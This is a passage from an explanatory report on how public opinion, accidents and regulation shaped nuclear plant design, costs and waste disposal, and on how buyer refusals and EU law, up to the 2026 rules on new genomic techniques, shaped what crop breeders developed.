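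An earlier fire led to an equally technical rule. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam seal around electrical cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables. Many cables for backup equipment ran close to those for the main equipment, so one fire could disable both. In 1980 the NRC required owners to keep such cables apart. Owners could, for example, use a barrier that resists fire for three hours, or leave 20 feet of space free of combustible material and add fire detectors and automatic sprinklers. Critics of the NRC may have hastened the rule, but its requirements were a response to the fire.

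Public pressure played a larger part in a law that California passed in 1976, three years before Three Mile Island. The law barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Legislators passed it shortly before a referendum on much stricter limits, which voters rejected. The law stopped utilities from ordering reactors in the country's most populous state, but it did not require any changes to reactor design. Even this law had a practical justification, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 after accepting that California wanted to avoid the economic risk of plants with nowhere to send their waste.

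Evacuation plans are harder to classify because both technical calculations and public alarm seem to have shaped the rules. In 1978 a federal task force proposed plans for protecting everyone within about ten miles of a plant, a distance it chose after calculating how far dangerous doses of radiation might spread. During the accident at Three Mile Island the next year, about 140,000 people left the area amid confusing official advice. The NRC began to require the plans in 1980, probably because the accident had alarmed the public and Congress.

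An accident both gives engineers new information and frightens voters, so the timing of a later rule does not show which of these led to it. Regulators also have mixed motives. They may require an extra inspection because it could catch a bad weld, because they expect questions from Congress, or for both reasons.

### What the rules did to costs

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) used five decades of American data to look for the causes of rising costs. Engineers usually expect later copies of a design to be cheaper than the first. But for each of the four standard designs that American utilities had built in the largest numbers, costs rose as more plants were built, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

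To find out what had become more expensive, they split the cost of one standard plant into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or the supervision of workers on site, and compared 1976 with 1987. They then calculated each account's share of the total increase. For instance, if supervision had gone up by $50 million and the whole plant by $500 million, supervision would have accounted for 10 percent of the rise.

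Indirect costs made up 72 percent of the increase. These cover engineering, management, temporary buildings and other support, rather than the materials, equipment and labour for the plant's physical parts. The reactor design stayed the same, so most of the extra money did not pay for a different reactor. According to a 1988 government cost database, the causes included the rapid growth of safety rules, designers' reactions to them, work that crews had to redo, and low morale.

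The effect of Three Mile Island is clearest in the speed of construction. The amount of steel and concrete that nuclear workers installed per hour dropped steeply between 1979 and 1980. Over the whole period, it fell five to six times as fast as in the construction industry generally. After the accident, builders had to document their work in more detail, and the NRC had recently begun to station inspectors permanently at plants. But workers also lost time for reasons that had little to do with safety rules. In a survey at six nuclear sites, missing tools and materials accounted for 27 percent of unproductive time.

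Eash-Gates and colleagues then studied changes up to 2017 in a single structure, the containment building, which is the airtight shell of steel and concrete designed to hold in radioactive material during an accident. They modelled its cost from the volume and price of each material and the wages and speed of the workers who installed it. Next they used patents, journal papers and engineering knowledge to judge why each of these factors had changed.

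They estimate that on-site safety interference, meaning the way inspections, supervision and quality checks slow construction, caused about 30 percent of the rise in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017. Research and development, which includes design changes, caused roughly another 30 percent. The remaining 40 percent or so came from declines in performance that no safety rule directly required, such as those caused by poor morale. The boundaries between these causes are a matter of judgment, because safety rules can also damage morale and influence designs.

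The largest design change came with the AP1000, a reactor by the American company Westinghouse that uses passive cooling. Older plants depend on electric pumps to cool the reactor after an emergency shutdown. Passive cooling relies instead on gravity, evaporation and the natural movement of air. In an accident at an AP1000, steam would condense on the inside of a steel vessel that encloses the reactor. Water from a tank on the roof would run down the outside of the vessel, and air flowing between the steel and the surrounding concrete building would carry the heat away.

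In the older design, a thin steel liner sat against the concrete wall, and the two layers resisted forces together. Westinghouse had to separate them to let the air flow between them, so the steel now had to withstand the pressure of an accident on its own. The steel shell was five times as thick in 2017 as in 1987, and the extra thickness was the largest single source of the increase in cost between those years, accounting for 70 percent of it. The new arrangement also allowed cheaper steel and faster assembly. These savings presumably explain why research and development has a much smaller net share over the full period.

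Westinghouse adopted passive cooling to make the AP1000 safer and simpler, not in response to public opinion. A later change to the reactor had more mixed origins. The NRC first approved the design in 2006. In 2009, eight years after the September 11 attacks, it required designers of new reactors to show that their plants could cope with the impact of a large airliner, and Westinghouse strengthened the outer building. The commission considered existing reactors safe enough without the rule and did not apply it to them. The attacks were evidence of a real threat, but they had also made the public far more afraid of it.

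The estimate that safety rules caused 30 percent of the cost increase applies only to the containment building, whose direct costs were 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. It can't be extended to nuclear power as a whole. The study measures the effects of regulation and has no data on public opinion. The NRC would still have written some of these rules if the public had been indifferent, but nobody has estimated how many.

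Reactor costs also depend heavily on the builders. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) starts from two cost models for the same type of American reactor entering service in 1987. In these models, a well-run project cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months, while a typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. Both had the same regulator, so strict rules alone cannot explain the difference of more than a billion dollars.

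Rules can still harm one project more than another, particularly when they change during construction, as happened repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s. Forsyth and colleagues attribute 36 percent of the extra cost of redoing work to the regulator. Redone work makes up just under half of the total overrun in their model, so rework caused by the regulator accounts for about 17 percent of the overrun. This figure depends heavily on their assumptions, including that the regulator was to blame whenever builders started with an incomplete design.

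### Plants that outlived their consent

The Long Island Lighting Company announced the Shoreham nuclear plant, about 60 miles east of Manhattan, in the 1960s and expected it to cost around $70 million. After Three Mile Island, thousands of people protested at the site. The new rule on emergency planning then greatly strengthened the opponents' position, because an evacuation plan normally needs local government's help. In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County decided that people could not evacuate Long Island safely in a serious accident, and it refused to take part in any plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

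The company finished the plant anyway and tested it at low power from 1985. The NRC granted a full operating licence in 1989, but by then the company had agreed to close the plant and sell it to the state for one dollar. Like Zwentendorf, the plant never went into commercial service. It had cost about $6 billion, most of which Long Island's electricity customers paid through their bills.

Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just across the border in New Hampshire, and failed. In 1987 the NRC had changed its rules to let it accept an emergency plan written by the owner if local officials refused to cooperate. Seabrook started commercial operation in 1990. In 1989 the NRC also created a combined licence, which lets a company get permission to build and operate a reactor before construction starts. This reduces the risk of another case like Shoreham, although a legislature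 can still change the law afterwards.

Germany changed its law several times while the same reactors were running. In April 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens limited how much more electricity each plant could generate, based on an average life of 32 years. A conservative-liberal coalition raised these limits in December 2010, and the owners planned around the longer lifetimes for only eight months. According to BASE, the German authority for the safety of nuclear waste management, parliament cancelled the increases in August 2011 and set a closing date for each plant.

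According to BASE, the German government announced a moratorium three days after the Fukushima disaster and ordered safety tests of every plant. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission found that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been. An ethics commission concluded that the country could give up nuclear power within a decade. Eight reactors immediately lost their permission to operate. The reactors themselves had not changed, but Fukushima was a reason to reconsider how likely a severe accident was. Public pressure was also strong. Two weeks after the disaster, the Greens made large gains in Baden-Württemberg's state election and went on to lead a state government that conservatives had run for almost sixty years.

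Public opinion then shifted again, but most of the reactors had already closed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Germany feared a gas shortage, parliament voted 375 to 216 to let the last three plants run for a few more months, according to BASE's *The debate on a lifetime extension for nuclear power plants*. They closed on 15 April 2023. In a Forsa poll that month, more than two-thirds of Germans wanted to keep reactors running or reconnect closed ones. The government had agreed in 2021 to pay the owners about €2.4 billion in compensation for the 2011 decision.

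Former managers of German nuclear plants have called for a restart, telling Chancellor Friedrich Merz in a letter that it was technically feasible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). They relied on a report by two groups, one of them openly pro-nuclear, which found that Germany could modernise up to 14 reactors. But all of the closed plants are at some stage of decommissioning, and the managers admit that the owners have no interest in running them under current conditions.

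In May 2025, Belgium's parliament voted by a large majority to repeal a 2003 law that required all seven of the country's reactors to close. Two more reactors still shut down later that year, leaving only two in operation (World Nuclear News, *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended*, 2026). The government wants to buy the whole fleet from the French company Engie to extend the lives of existing reactors and build new ones. In November 2026 the two sides still disagreed about the price and gave themselves until 12 December.

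Swiss voters approved a ban on new nuclear plants only in 2017. Parliament voted to lift it in June 2026, and opponents have since collected more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, which could take place as early as 28 February 2027 (Le News, *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants*, 2026). The campaign will probably be as much about winter electricity as about safety, because Switzerland relies on imports in the coldest months.

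The outcome of a referendum can depend on its voting rules, as it did in Taiwan. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, and in a referendum that August about 74 percent of voters supported restarting it if the authorities confirmed that it was safe. The proposal still failed because it also needed yes votes from at least a quarter of the electorate, whereas Austria's referendum on the Zwentendorf plant required only a simple majority.

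Public support for nuclear power is easier to restore than a closed reactor. Once owners stop maintaining a plant, its staff find other jobs and crews begin to dismantle the equipment, so if the public changes its mind again a few years later, it may be too late to save the plant. A law that closes reactors can therefore have a permanent effect even if the public supports it only briefly.

### Waste that people can get back

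Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Engineers have long favoured burying it several hundred metres down in stable rock, then filling in the tunnels so that no one has to look after them. In several countries, people objected that burial would be impossible to undo and that officials had chosen sites without asking them.

In 1998 a Canadian federal review panel led by Blair Seaborn reported on a plan to bury spent fuel in the hard rock of the Canadian Shield. The panel found that, on balance, the developers had shown the plan to be technically safe well enough for that early stage, but that it lacked broad public support. It advised the government not to look for a site yet.

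Canada then set up a new organisation, which consulted the public and in 2005 proposed a different plan. Operators would monitor the waste for a long period and be able to retrieve it, and the repository would be built only in a willing community. Twenty-two communities expressed interest. In November 2024 the organisation chose a site in northwestern Ontario, after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had agreed to go ahead with the process.

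In France, residents resisted test drilling so strongly that the prime minister, Michel Rocard, suspended it in 1990. Parliament ordered research into reversible disposal of nuclear waste the following year. In 2006 it required any deep repository to remain reversible for at least 100 years, so that later generations could change their minds.

This requirement means that the containers have to remain strong enough for a machine to grip and move them decades later, and the tunnels need support and ventilation for longer. It may also make a repository less safe in some ways. Water and intruders can enter an open tunnel more easily than a sealed one, and future governments have to keep paying for guards and maintenance.

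Making waste retrievable is partly a concession to opponents, but it also has technical advantages. Between 1967 and 1978, German authorities put about 126,000 containers of less radioactive waste into a former salt mine called Asse. Water has since leaked into the mine, and they now plan to remove the waste. This will be slow and expensive because nobody designed the mine for it. The United States has required retrievability since 1982, partly because spent fuel might one day be worth recovering.

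The American search for a nuclear waste site failed because the state chosen to host it did not consent. In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the only candidate. Nevada fought the project for more than twenty years, and the Obama administration abandoned it after the government had spent around $15 billion. In 2012 a federal commission recommended consent-based siting, in which communities volunteer and can withdraw.

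Sweden began seeking volunteer municipalities to host its nuclear waste repository in 1992, after protesters had driven away drilling crews. Two northern municipalities rejected the repository in local referendums. The waste company later chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, which already had a nuclear plant, and construction began in 2025. Willing hosts are often places where people already know the industry and many depend on it for work. Knowing the industry may make their consent better informed, but depending on it for jobs also makes it harder for them to refuse.

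Local consent to a repository can depend on national decisions about reactors. People may accept a fixed amount of waste from an industry that is closing, but object if the country starts producing more. Germany is still looking for a site, and BASE warns that reopening the phase-out debate could jeopardise the confidence it is trying to build.

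## Genetically modified crops: how buyers and European law changed what breeders made

Genetically modified seed reaches the public through farmers, grain traders, food manufacturers and supermarkets, and any of these can refuse it. A maker of frozen chips or a foreign flour miller sometimes stopped a crop that regulators considered safe. Opponents of nuclear reactors fought them mainly through laws, courts and referendums, because reactors are few and large and governments license each one.

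### Three ways to change a plant's DNA

Transgenesis moves a gene into a plant from a species it could not breed with. Insect-resistant maize, for example, uses a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) to make a protein that kills certain caterpillars. Scientists copy the gene and attach a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches it on. They get it into plant cells either with a microbe that naturally inserts DNA into plants or by firing metal particles coated with the DNA at the cells. Few cells take up the gene, and it lands at an unpredictable place in their DNA. The scientists have to find those cells, grow whole plants from them and discard the plants in which the gene works badly or has damaged another gene.

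Cisgenesis uses similar laboratory methods, but the gene comes from a plant that breeders could have crossed with the crop. Its main advantage is speed. Breeders started crossing a gene for blight resistance from a wild Mexican potato into cultivated potatoes in 1959 and needed about 46 years to produce varieties that farmers could grow. Each cross brought in unwanted wild genes, which took further generations to remove. Cisgenesis avoids this by transferring only the wanted gene. In a variant called intragenesis, scientists rearrange pieces of DNA from related plants into a new combination.

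Gene editing changes the plant's own DNA at a chosen place. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short guide molecule that matches about 20 letters of the plant's DNA and leads a cutting protein to that spot. The cell repairs the cut, often losing or adding a few letters, which can switch a gene off. *Update on gene editing in agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) repeats a comparison of CRISPR to a surgical scalpel by Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors. Others have likened transgenesis to a blacksmith's hammer. However, CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place or removes more DNA than intended.

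Breeders have also altered DNA much more crudely for almost a century. They expose seeds or buds to radiation or chemicals, which cause many random mutations, and keep the few plants that turn out better. The red grapefruit Rio Red was bred this way. European law has never required such plants to go through the approval process for genetically modified organisms (GMOs), and this exemption later became central to the dispute over gene editing.

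### European opinion and the scientific evidence

The European Union's polling programme, Eurobarometer, surveyed opinion on biotechnology in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2010. The 2005 survey covered 25,000 people.

The campaign group GMWatch, which opposes modified crops, reports in *Eurobarometer* that support for modified food trended downward from 1996 to 2010. By 2010, only 5 percent of Europeans strongly supported such food, and opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one on average. In Spain, where farmers were already growing modified maize, support fell by 20 percent in the last five years of that period.

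Support for modified food partly recovered in 2002, rising in most countries though not in Italy, France or the Netherlands, according to Scoop's *Research shows Euros more optimistic about biotech*. Most respondents still said they would not buy or eat it. Opinion of biotechnology as a whole was much better. Of those who had a view, 44 percent were positive and 17 percent pessimistic. George Gaskell, who coordinated the analysis of the 2005 survey, found growing confidence in medical and industrial biotechnology but continued opposition to its use in farming and food, according to Issues Online's *Biotechnology*. Europeans accepted the movement of genes between species in some settings, since diabetics inject human insulin made by transgenic microbes. They may have accepted insulin because it obviously benefits patients, whereas the first modified crops mainly benefited farmers and seed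 companies.

In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a tomato paste made from modified tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans, but sales then fell and the chains withdrew it in 1999. The tomatoes had not changed. But in March 1996, after years of official reassurance, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. The first large shipments of modified American soybeans arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them. Gaskell, Stares and colleagues (2010), in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, trace a crisis of confidence in technology and regulation during the 1990s to BSE and contaminated blood, among other causes. They thought this crisis was fading by 2010 but found views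 on modified food still entrenched.

Support in Europe fell over the same years that evidence of the food's safety grew. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 research projects that the EU had funded over 25 years and concluded that modified organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about food in 2016. Many opponents said their objection was moral and did not depend on the size of the risk.

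The evidence about farmland was less favourable. In British field trials that ended in 2003, the weedkiller worked so well that fields of herbicide-tolerant beet and spring rapeseed had fewer weeds, bees and butterflies than conventional fields. Modified maize fields had more weeds and insects than conventional ones. The National Academies found that heavy reliance on one weedkiller had produced resistant weeds, a major problem for American farmers. These harms came from how farmers used a trait, and a conventionally bred crop with the same trait could cause them too.

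European concern may have eased since then, although the polls are hard to compare. In 2010, 66 percent of Europeans said they were worried about GMOs in food. In 2019, respondents could choose only a few concerns from a list, and 27 percent chose genetically modified ingredients. The most common choices in 2025 were pesticide residues, at 39 percent, and residues of antibiotics, hormones or steroids in meat, at 36 percent, according to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA 2025). Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), a legal analysis sympathetic to the new techniques, finds the low concern about GMOs unsurprising because Europeans almost never encounter authorised GMO products in their food. If so, the polls are weak evidence of how people would react if these foods returned to the shops.

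### Rules based on the method

European law on GMOs is process-based, meaning that the way a plant was made triggers the rules. A developer who inserts a gene must submit a risk assessment and a method for detecting the plant, wait for authorisation, and label the product. Canada's regulation is product-based, meaning that it depends on the properties of the finished plant, so Canada assesses any plant with a sufficiently new trait, even if it came from ordinary crossing.

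A herbicide-tolerant plant can encourage resistant weeds however breeders made it, so a rule based on the method rather than the plant's properties may miss this hazard. But regulators can check the method before anyone knows what the new properties will do, and many consumers care about the method for reasons unrelated to physical risk.

In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorisations of modified crops until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on keeping records that trace products from seed to shop. The five had enough votes to block them. After approving a modified crop in 1998, the EU did not approve another until May 2004, when it allowed imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn. By then it had introduced the new rules, including labels for any food with more than 0.9 percent of an approved modified ingredient.

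The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel found that the EU had in effect operated a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, causing undue delay. The panel did not decide whether modified foods were safe. The ruling had little effect on what European farmers grew. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation without scientific evidence of risk. That year 17 of the then 28 opted out for their whole territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom did so for part of theirs.

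Europe nevertheless imports many millions of tonnes of soya a year, mostly genetically modified, to feed pigs, poultry and cattle. The law does not require meat, milk or eggs to carry a label saying that the animals ate modified feed. The EU has been far more willing to give modified crops to animals than to grow them or sell them as food.

### Designs that companies dropped

**Antibiotic-resistance genes.** Early developers of modified crops needed a way to find the few cells that had taken up a new gene. They usually attached a second gene, called a marker, that protects cells from an antibiotic, and then treated all the cells with that antibiotic so that only the modified ones survived. The marker has no use in the field, but it remains in the plant.

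Critics feared that bacteria in the gut or soil could pick up the antibiotic-resistance marker gene and cause infections that were harder to treat. In 1996 British government advisers objected to a maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy that contained a gene for resistance to ampicillin, a common antibiotic. The EU approved the maize the next year, but Austria and Luxembourg soon banned it. In 2001 the EU decided to phase out resistance markers that might harm health or the environment, by the end of 2004 for commercial plants and 2008 for research trials. Regulators had a medical reason for caution, although working genes very rarely transfer from plants to bacteria and many bacteria already carry resistance genes.

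Developers found several alternatives. They could put the marker on a separate piece of DNA, which often landed on a different chromosome, then cross the plants and keep offspring without it. They could also place sequences on either side of the marker that let an enzyme cut it out later. Some maize developers instead used a gene that lets cells live on mannose, a sugar most plant cells cannot feed on. These methods add work and often a generation or more of breeding. Crossing is particularly unsuitable for potatoes and apples, which growers propagate from tubers or cuttings, because it breaks up the combination of genes that makes a variety worth growing.

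The German company BASF kept a marker for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin in its Amflora potato, which produced starch for paper and glue. In 2009 EFSA concluded that the marker was unlikely to cause harm, though two of its experts dissented. The EU approved the potato in 2010 after a procedure lasting more than a decade. In January 2012 BASF gave up on modified crops for the European market, saying that most consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept them. The marker was only one cause of the potato's failure, but opponents would have had one less objection without it.

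In March 1998 the cotton seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture received a patent on plants whose seeds would not germinate. The plants would carry a gene for a toxin that acts late in the seed's development, and a piece of DNA would block that gene. Before selling the seed, the company would treat it with a chemical that switched on an enzyme to cut out the blocking DNA. The farmer could grow a normal crop, but its seeds would die, so the farmer would have to buy new seed every year.

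Campaigners named the sterile-seed technology "Terminator" and argued that it threatened the many poor farmers who save their own seed. Monsanto, then the leading developer of modified crops, was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land. Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded crop research for poor countries, urged Monsanto to renounce the technology. In an open letter to Conway in October 1999, Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, committed the company not to commercialise sterile seed. He left open other ways to protect genes, such as making only the added trait stop working in the next generation.

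The pledge probably cost Monsanto little at the time, because the sterile-seed system was still years from market. Maize companies already sold hybrids whose saved seed yields poorly, and Monsanto used contracts and patents to stop farmers from saving soybean and cotton seed. It later sued more than a hundred American farmers. Monsanto did give up a possible means of containment. One of opponents' environmental concerns was that modified plants would survive in the wild, which sterile seeds could have prevented.

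Monsanto's NewLeaf potato, which American regulators cleared in 1995, carried a Bt gene that protected it from the Colorado potato beetle. Later versions also resisted viruses. NewLeaf potatoes never covered more than about 4 percent of the American potato area. In late 1999 McCain, a large producer of frozen chips, said it would stop accepting modified potatoes, and other processors followed in 2000 as McDonald's and other big customers rejected them. Monsanto closed its potato business in 2001.

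These buyers had commercial reasons to reject the potato even if they thought it was safe. A restaurant chain gained almost nothing from a potato that saved farmers insecticide, while a boycott could have been expensive. Processors would also have had to store modified potatoes separately to keep serving customers in Japan and Europe. NewLeaf also faced competition from imidacloprid, an insecticide that Bayer introduced in the mid-1990s. It controlled both the beetle and the aphids that spread viruses, so many farmers saw little reason to pay extra for modified seed. When NewLeaf disappeared, they continued to rely on insecticides. The EU banned outdoor use of imidacloprid in 2018 because of its danger to bees.

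On 10 May 2004, Monsanto announced that it would defer selling wheat modified to tolerate its weedkiller Roundup. The United States exported about half of its wheat, and the Canadian Wheat Board, which sold western Canada's crop abroad, said that more than 80 percent of its customers did not want modified wheat. Many farmers feared losing these markets even if they never planted modified wheat themselves, because grain from different farms mixes in elevators and ships.

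Monsanto said that spring wheat was a less attractive business than its other projects and that farmers were planting almost a quarter less of it than in 1997. Exporters' resistance is also a plausible explanation, and the two are connected, because a wheat that exporters refused would have been a poor investment. Safety regulators did not stop the wheat. Two months after the announcement, the US Food and Drug Administration finished its review with no further questions about the wheat as food.

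The buyers' position hardly changed for years. When a few plants of this wheat turned up on an Oregon farm in 2013, Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases of American wheat. Argentina approved a drought-tolerant modified wheat in 2020 on condition that Brazil, its largest customer, agreed to import it, which Brazil did the next year.

The refusals affected wheat and potatoes much more than maize and soybeans. Breeders used similar methods to modify all four, and an engineer would not have predicted the difference from the plants' genes alone. People eat wheat and potatoes directly, whereas animals eat much of the maize and soybeans.

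### Genes from relatives, and the 2018 ruling

In the 2000s, researchers at Wageningen University in the Netherlands promoted cisgenesis as a distinct method and argued that the law should treat cisgenic plants more leniently than transgenic ones. They and others developed potatoes resistant to late blight, the disease behind the Irish famine, and apples resistant to scab. According to Verfassungsblog, both could greatly reduce fungicide use.

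Breeders avoided foreign genes partly in response to opposition, but doing so limits which traits they can add. No potato relative has the Bt gene, so a cisgenic potato cannot use it against beetles. Cisgenesis works best when a wild relative already has the needed trait, as with many disease resistances.

Gene editing spread because it is cheap, quick and accurate, and public opinion had less influence on it. Laboratories also use it on animals and human cells. Companies hoped that edited crops would also escape GMO rules, since many contain no added gene. The United States and Argentina exempted many of them.

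The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups challenged France's treatment of new methods of causing mutations. The EU's 2001 GMO directive exempts methods with a long safety record, such as radiation. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption does not cover techniques that appeared or were mostly developed after the directive. A plant with one edited DNA letter therefore needed the same kind of authorisation as a plant with a bacterial gene, while a plant with many random mutations from radiation needed none.

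The court interpreted the directive without measuring the relative danger of the plants. It considered that the new methods might prove to have risks similar to those of transgenesis, and that exempting them would undermine the law's precautionary aim. The ruling also created a practical problem, because applicants for authorisation had to provide a test that could identify their plant. No laboratory can tell whether a small mutation came from CRISPR, radiation or chance if the DNA is the same. Verfassungsblog calls the result a regulatory limbo in which such plants could not be authorised in practice.

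### The regulation of June 2026

On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted new rules for plants made with what the EU calls new genomic techniques. The rules cover targeted mutagenesis (editing a plant's own DNA) and cisgenesis. Transgenic plants remain under the old law. The new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*.

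The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to plants that nature or conventional breeding could produce, and GMO law no longer applies to them. All others are Category 2 and still need a risk assessment, authorisation, traceability and GMO labels. Member states can ban the cultivation of Category 2 plants but not Category 1 plants.

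To qualify for Category 1, a plant made by targeted mutagenesis may contain only substitutions or insertions of up to 20 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) and deletions of any length. Each protein-coding sequence may have at most three such changes. Changes in regulatory sequences and in introns, the stretches within a gene that the cell cuts out before making the protein, do not count towards this limit.

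There is no length limit for cisgenesis. Breeders may insert a continuous piece of DNA from the breeders' gene pool, which includes every species they could cross with the crop conventionally, even with difficulty. They may also replace some of the plant's DNA with such a piece, or reverse or move a continuous piece of the plant's own DNA. The change must either produce a combination of DNA that already exists in the gene pool or avoid interrupting any of the plant's genes. This condition excludes many intragenic plants, because EFSA found that they could pose new hazards that cisgenic plants did not.

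The total may not exceed 20 changes per monoploid genome (one basic set of chromosomes). The limit is therefore 40 changes for maize, which has two sets, 80 for cultivated potatoes, which have four, and 120 for bread wheat, which has six.

A plant is excluded from Category 1 if it has been changed to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance, however small the change. The stated reasons are resistant weeds, heavier herbicide use and harm to pollinators.

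Food from Category 1 plants needs no special label, but bags of seed must carry the mark "NGT-1" and the plant's identification number. A public database will list every approved plant. Organic farmers may not use either category, although an accidental trace of a Category 1 plant does not break the organic rules.

The EU's new rules still depend partly on how a plant was bred, although AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* describes the change as a move from process-based to product-based regulation. The finished plant's DNA now decides its category, but a breeder who gets the same mutation with radiation instead of gene editing needs no verification, seed label or database entry and can sell to organic farmers. The exclusion of herbicide tolerance also applies only to NGT plants, even though the regulation acknowledges that herbicide-tolerant crops can cause resistant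 weeds "regardless of the breeding technique".

### How legal limits become design rules

A breeder can check a planned change against these limits before starting work.

| Planned change | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a whole gene of 5,000 nucleotides | Category 1 | Deletions may have any length |
| Insert 15 new nucleotides | Category 1 | Within the limit of 20 |
| Insert 25 nucleotides that no crossable plant has | Category 2 | Over the limit of 20 |
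| Insert a complete resistance gene from a wild relative without interrupting another gene | Category 1 | The gene comes from the breeders' gene pool |
| Change one nucleotide so that the plant tolerates a weedkiller | Category 2 | Excluded trait |
| Insert a gene from a bacterium | Old GMO law | Transgenesis |

The limits favour some solutions over others that would work just as well in the plant. The most direct way to make a gene more active might be to insert a strong artificial promoter several hundred nucleotides long, but this would put the plant in Category 2. A breeder could instead delete a short sequence that reduces the gene's activity, or use a promoter from a wild relative.

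A breeder who alters a protein at four distant points with separate changes would also exceed the limit of three changes in its coding sequence. It may be worth searching wild relatives for a natural version of the gene with all four differences, which the breeder could swap in as a single piece. If the four points instead lie within 20 nucleotides of each other, one substitution might be enough.

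The final limit of 120 total changes matters for wheat. In 2018 a Spanish team reported bread wheat with mutations in up to 35 of 45 genes for a group of gluten proteins that trigger coeliac disease. The Commission's 2023 proposal allowed 20 changes per plant, whatever the crop, which would have put this wheat in Category 2. Even if each edited gene counts twice because chromosomes come in pairs, the total would be 70, well below the final limit.

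Gene editing has revived the old difficulty with marker genes in a new form. Scientists often insert the genes for CRISPR's cutting tool into a plant and remove them after editing. Temporary additions do not count under the regulation, but applicants have to show that no foreign DNA remains. In wheat, breeders can usually remove it by crossing the plants and selecting offspring that lack it. In potatoes or grapevines, they may prefer to put the cutting protein and its guide RNA directly into the cells, where both soon break down, although growing whole plants from such cells can be hard.

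Breeders may be able to exceed the total limit by crossing plants. Conventionally bred offspring of Category 1 plants stay in Category 1 without a new check unless someone edits them again. A breeder could therefore cross a maize line that has 30 changes with one that has 30 different changes and combine all 60 in their descendants, although a plant given all 60 at once would not qualify. According to Verfassungsblog, it is still unclear whether breeders could edit a plant in several rounds and have it qualify each time.

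Authorities must decide within about three months whether a plant meets the Category 1 criteria, and they do not assess its risks, whereas GMO authorisations commonly take years. A company choosing between two otherwise equal designs will therefore almost always choose the one that fits Category 1.

But the European Commission can also change the limits if new science shows that nature or conventional breeding produces larger or smaller changes than those the criteria are based on. A new variety often takes about ten years to develop, and the Commission expects breeders to base long-term investments on the criteria. However, it plans to adopt the detailed rules on proving compliance only in early 2028, so breeders who start now do not know exactly what evidence they will need.

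### Reform or deregulation

Supporters argue that the old rules were stricter than the risks justified. They see no reason to make developers pay for years of extra tests on a plant that could have arisen by chance or from radiation. They also expect small breeders to benefit, because only large companies could afford GMO authorisation. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, called the vote a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. In support of the change, Verfassungsblog cites a 1992 statement by the European consumers' organisation that regulators could agree on faster procedures for some products once they had enough experience with full assessments.

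Critics, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth Europe, call the law a de facto deregulation of GMOs. This is accurate for Category 1 plants, which the law exempts from GMO risk assessment, traceability and food labelling. The two sides disagree about whether these plants ever needed those rules. In an amendment to reject the text, published by the European Parliament (2026), opponents argued that the equivalence criteria have no scientific basis that guarantees a lower risk. They have a point about the numerical limits, because risk does not jump between 20 and 21 inserted nucleotides, and a single small mutation can in principle make a plant more toxic. But the limits are meant to identify plants that conventional breeding could have produced, and conventionally bred plants are occasionally harmful too.

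ENSSER, a network of critical scientists, says in *Slovak Academy of Science support of NGT Regulation is not aligned* that new genomic techniques (NGTs) are highly DNA-damaging and less precise than their supporters claim. CRISPR causes unintended changes, but radiation usually causes many more, and Europeans have eaten plants bred using radiation for decades. ENSSER's argument would be a stronger case for testing all new varieties than for testing only edited ones.

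Other objections concern who benefits and who gets to choose, which safety tests cannot settle. Companies can patent NGT plants, and the Austrian seed savers' association Arche Noah warned of a "wave of patents", according to GMWatch's *Review 606*. Developers will have to declare their patents in the public database, but they will not have to license them to other breeders. In 2024 researchers at the University of Bayreuth convened a citizens' jury on the techniques. Verfassungsblog reports that the jury wanted no patents on such plants, and that labelling divided its members more than any other topic.

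Governments were also divided when member states voted on the text on 21 April 2026. Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against it, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to minutes of the Council of the EU. The campaign group Inf'OGM reports that the 18 states in favour represented 66.59 percent of the EU's population. The threshold is 65 percent, so the text would have failed if a country the size of Portugal had changed sides.

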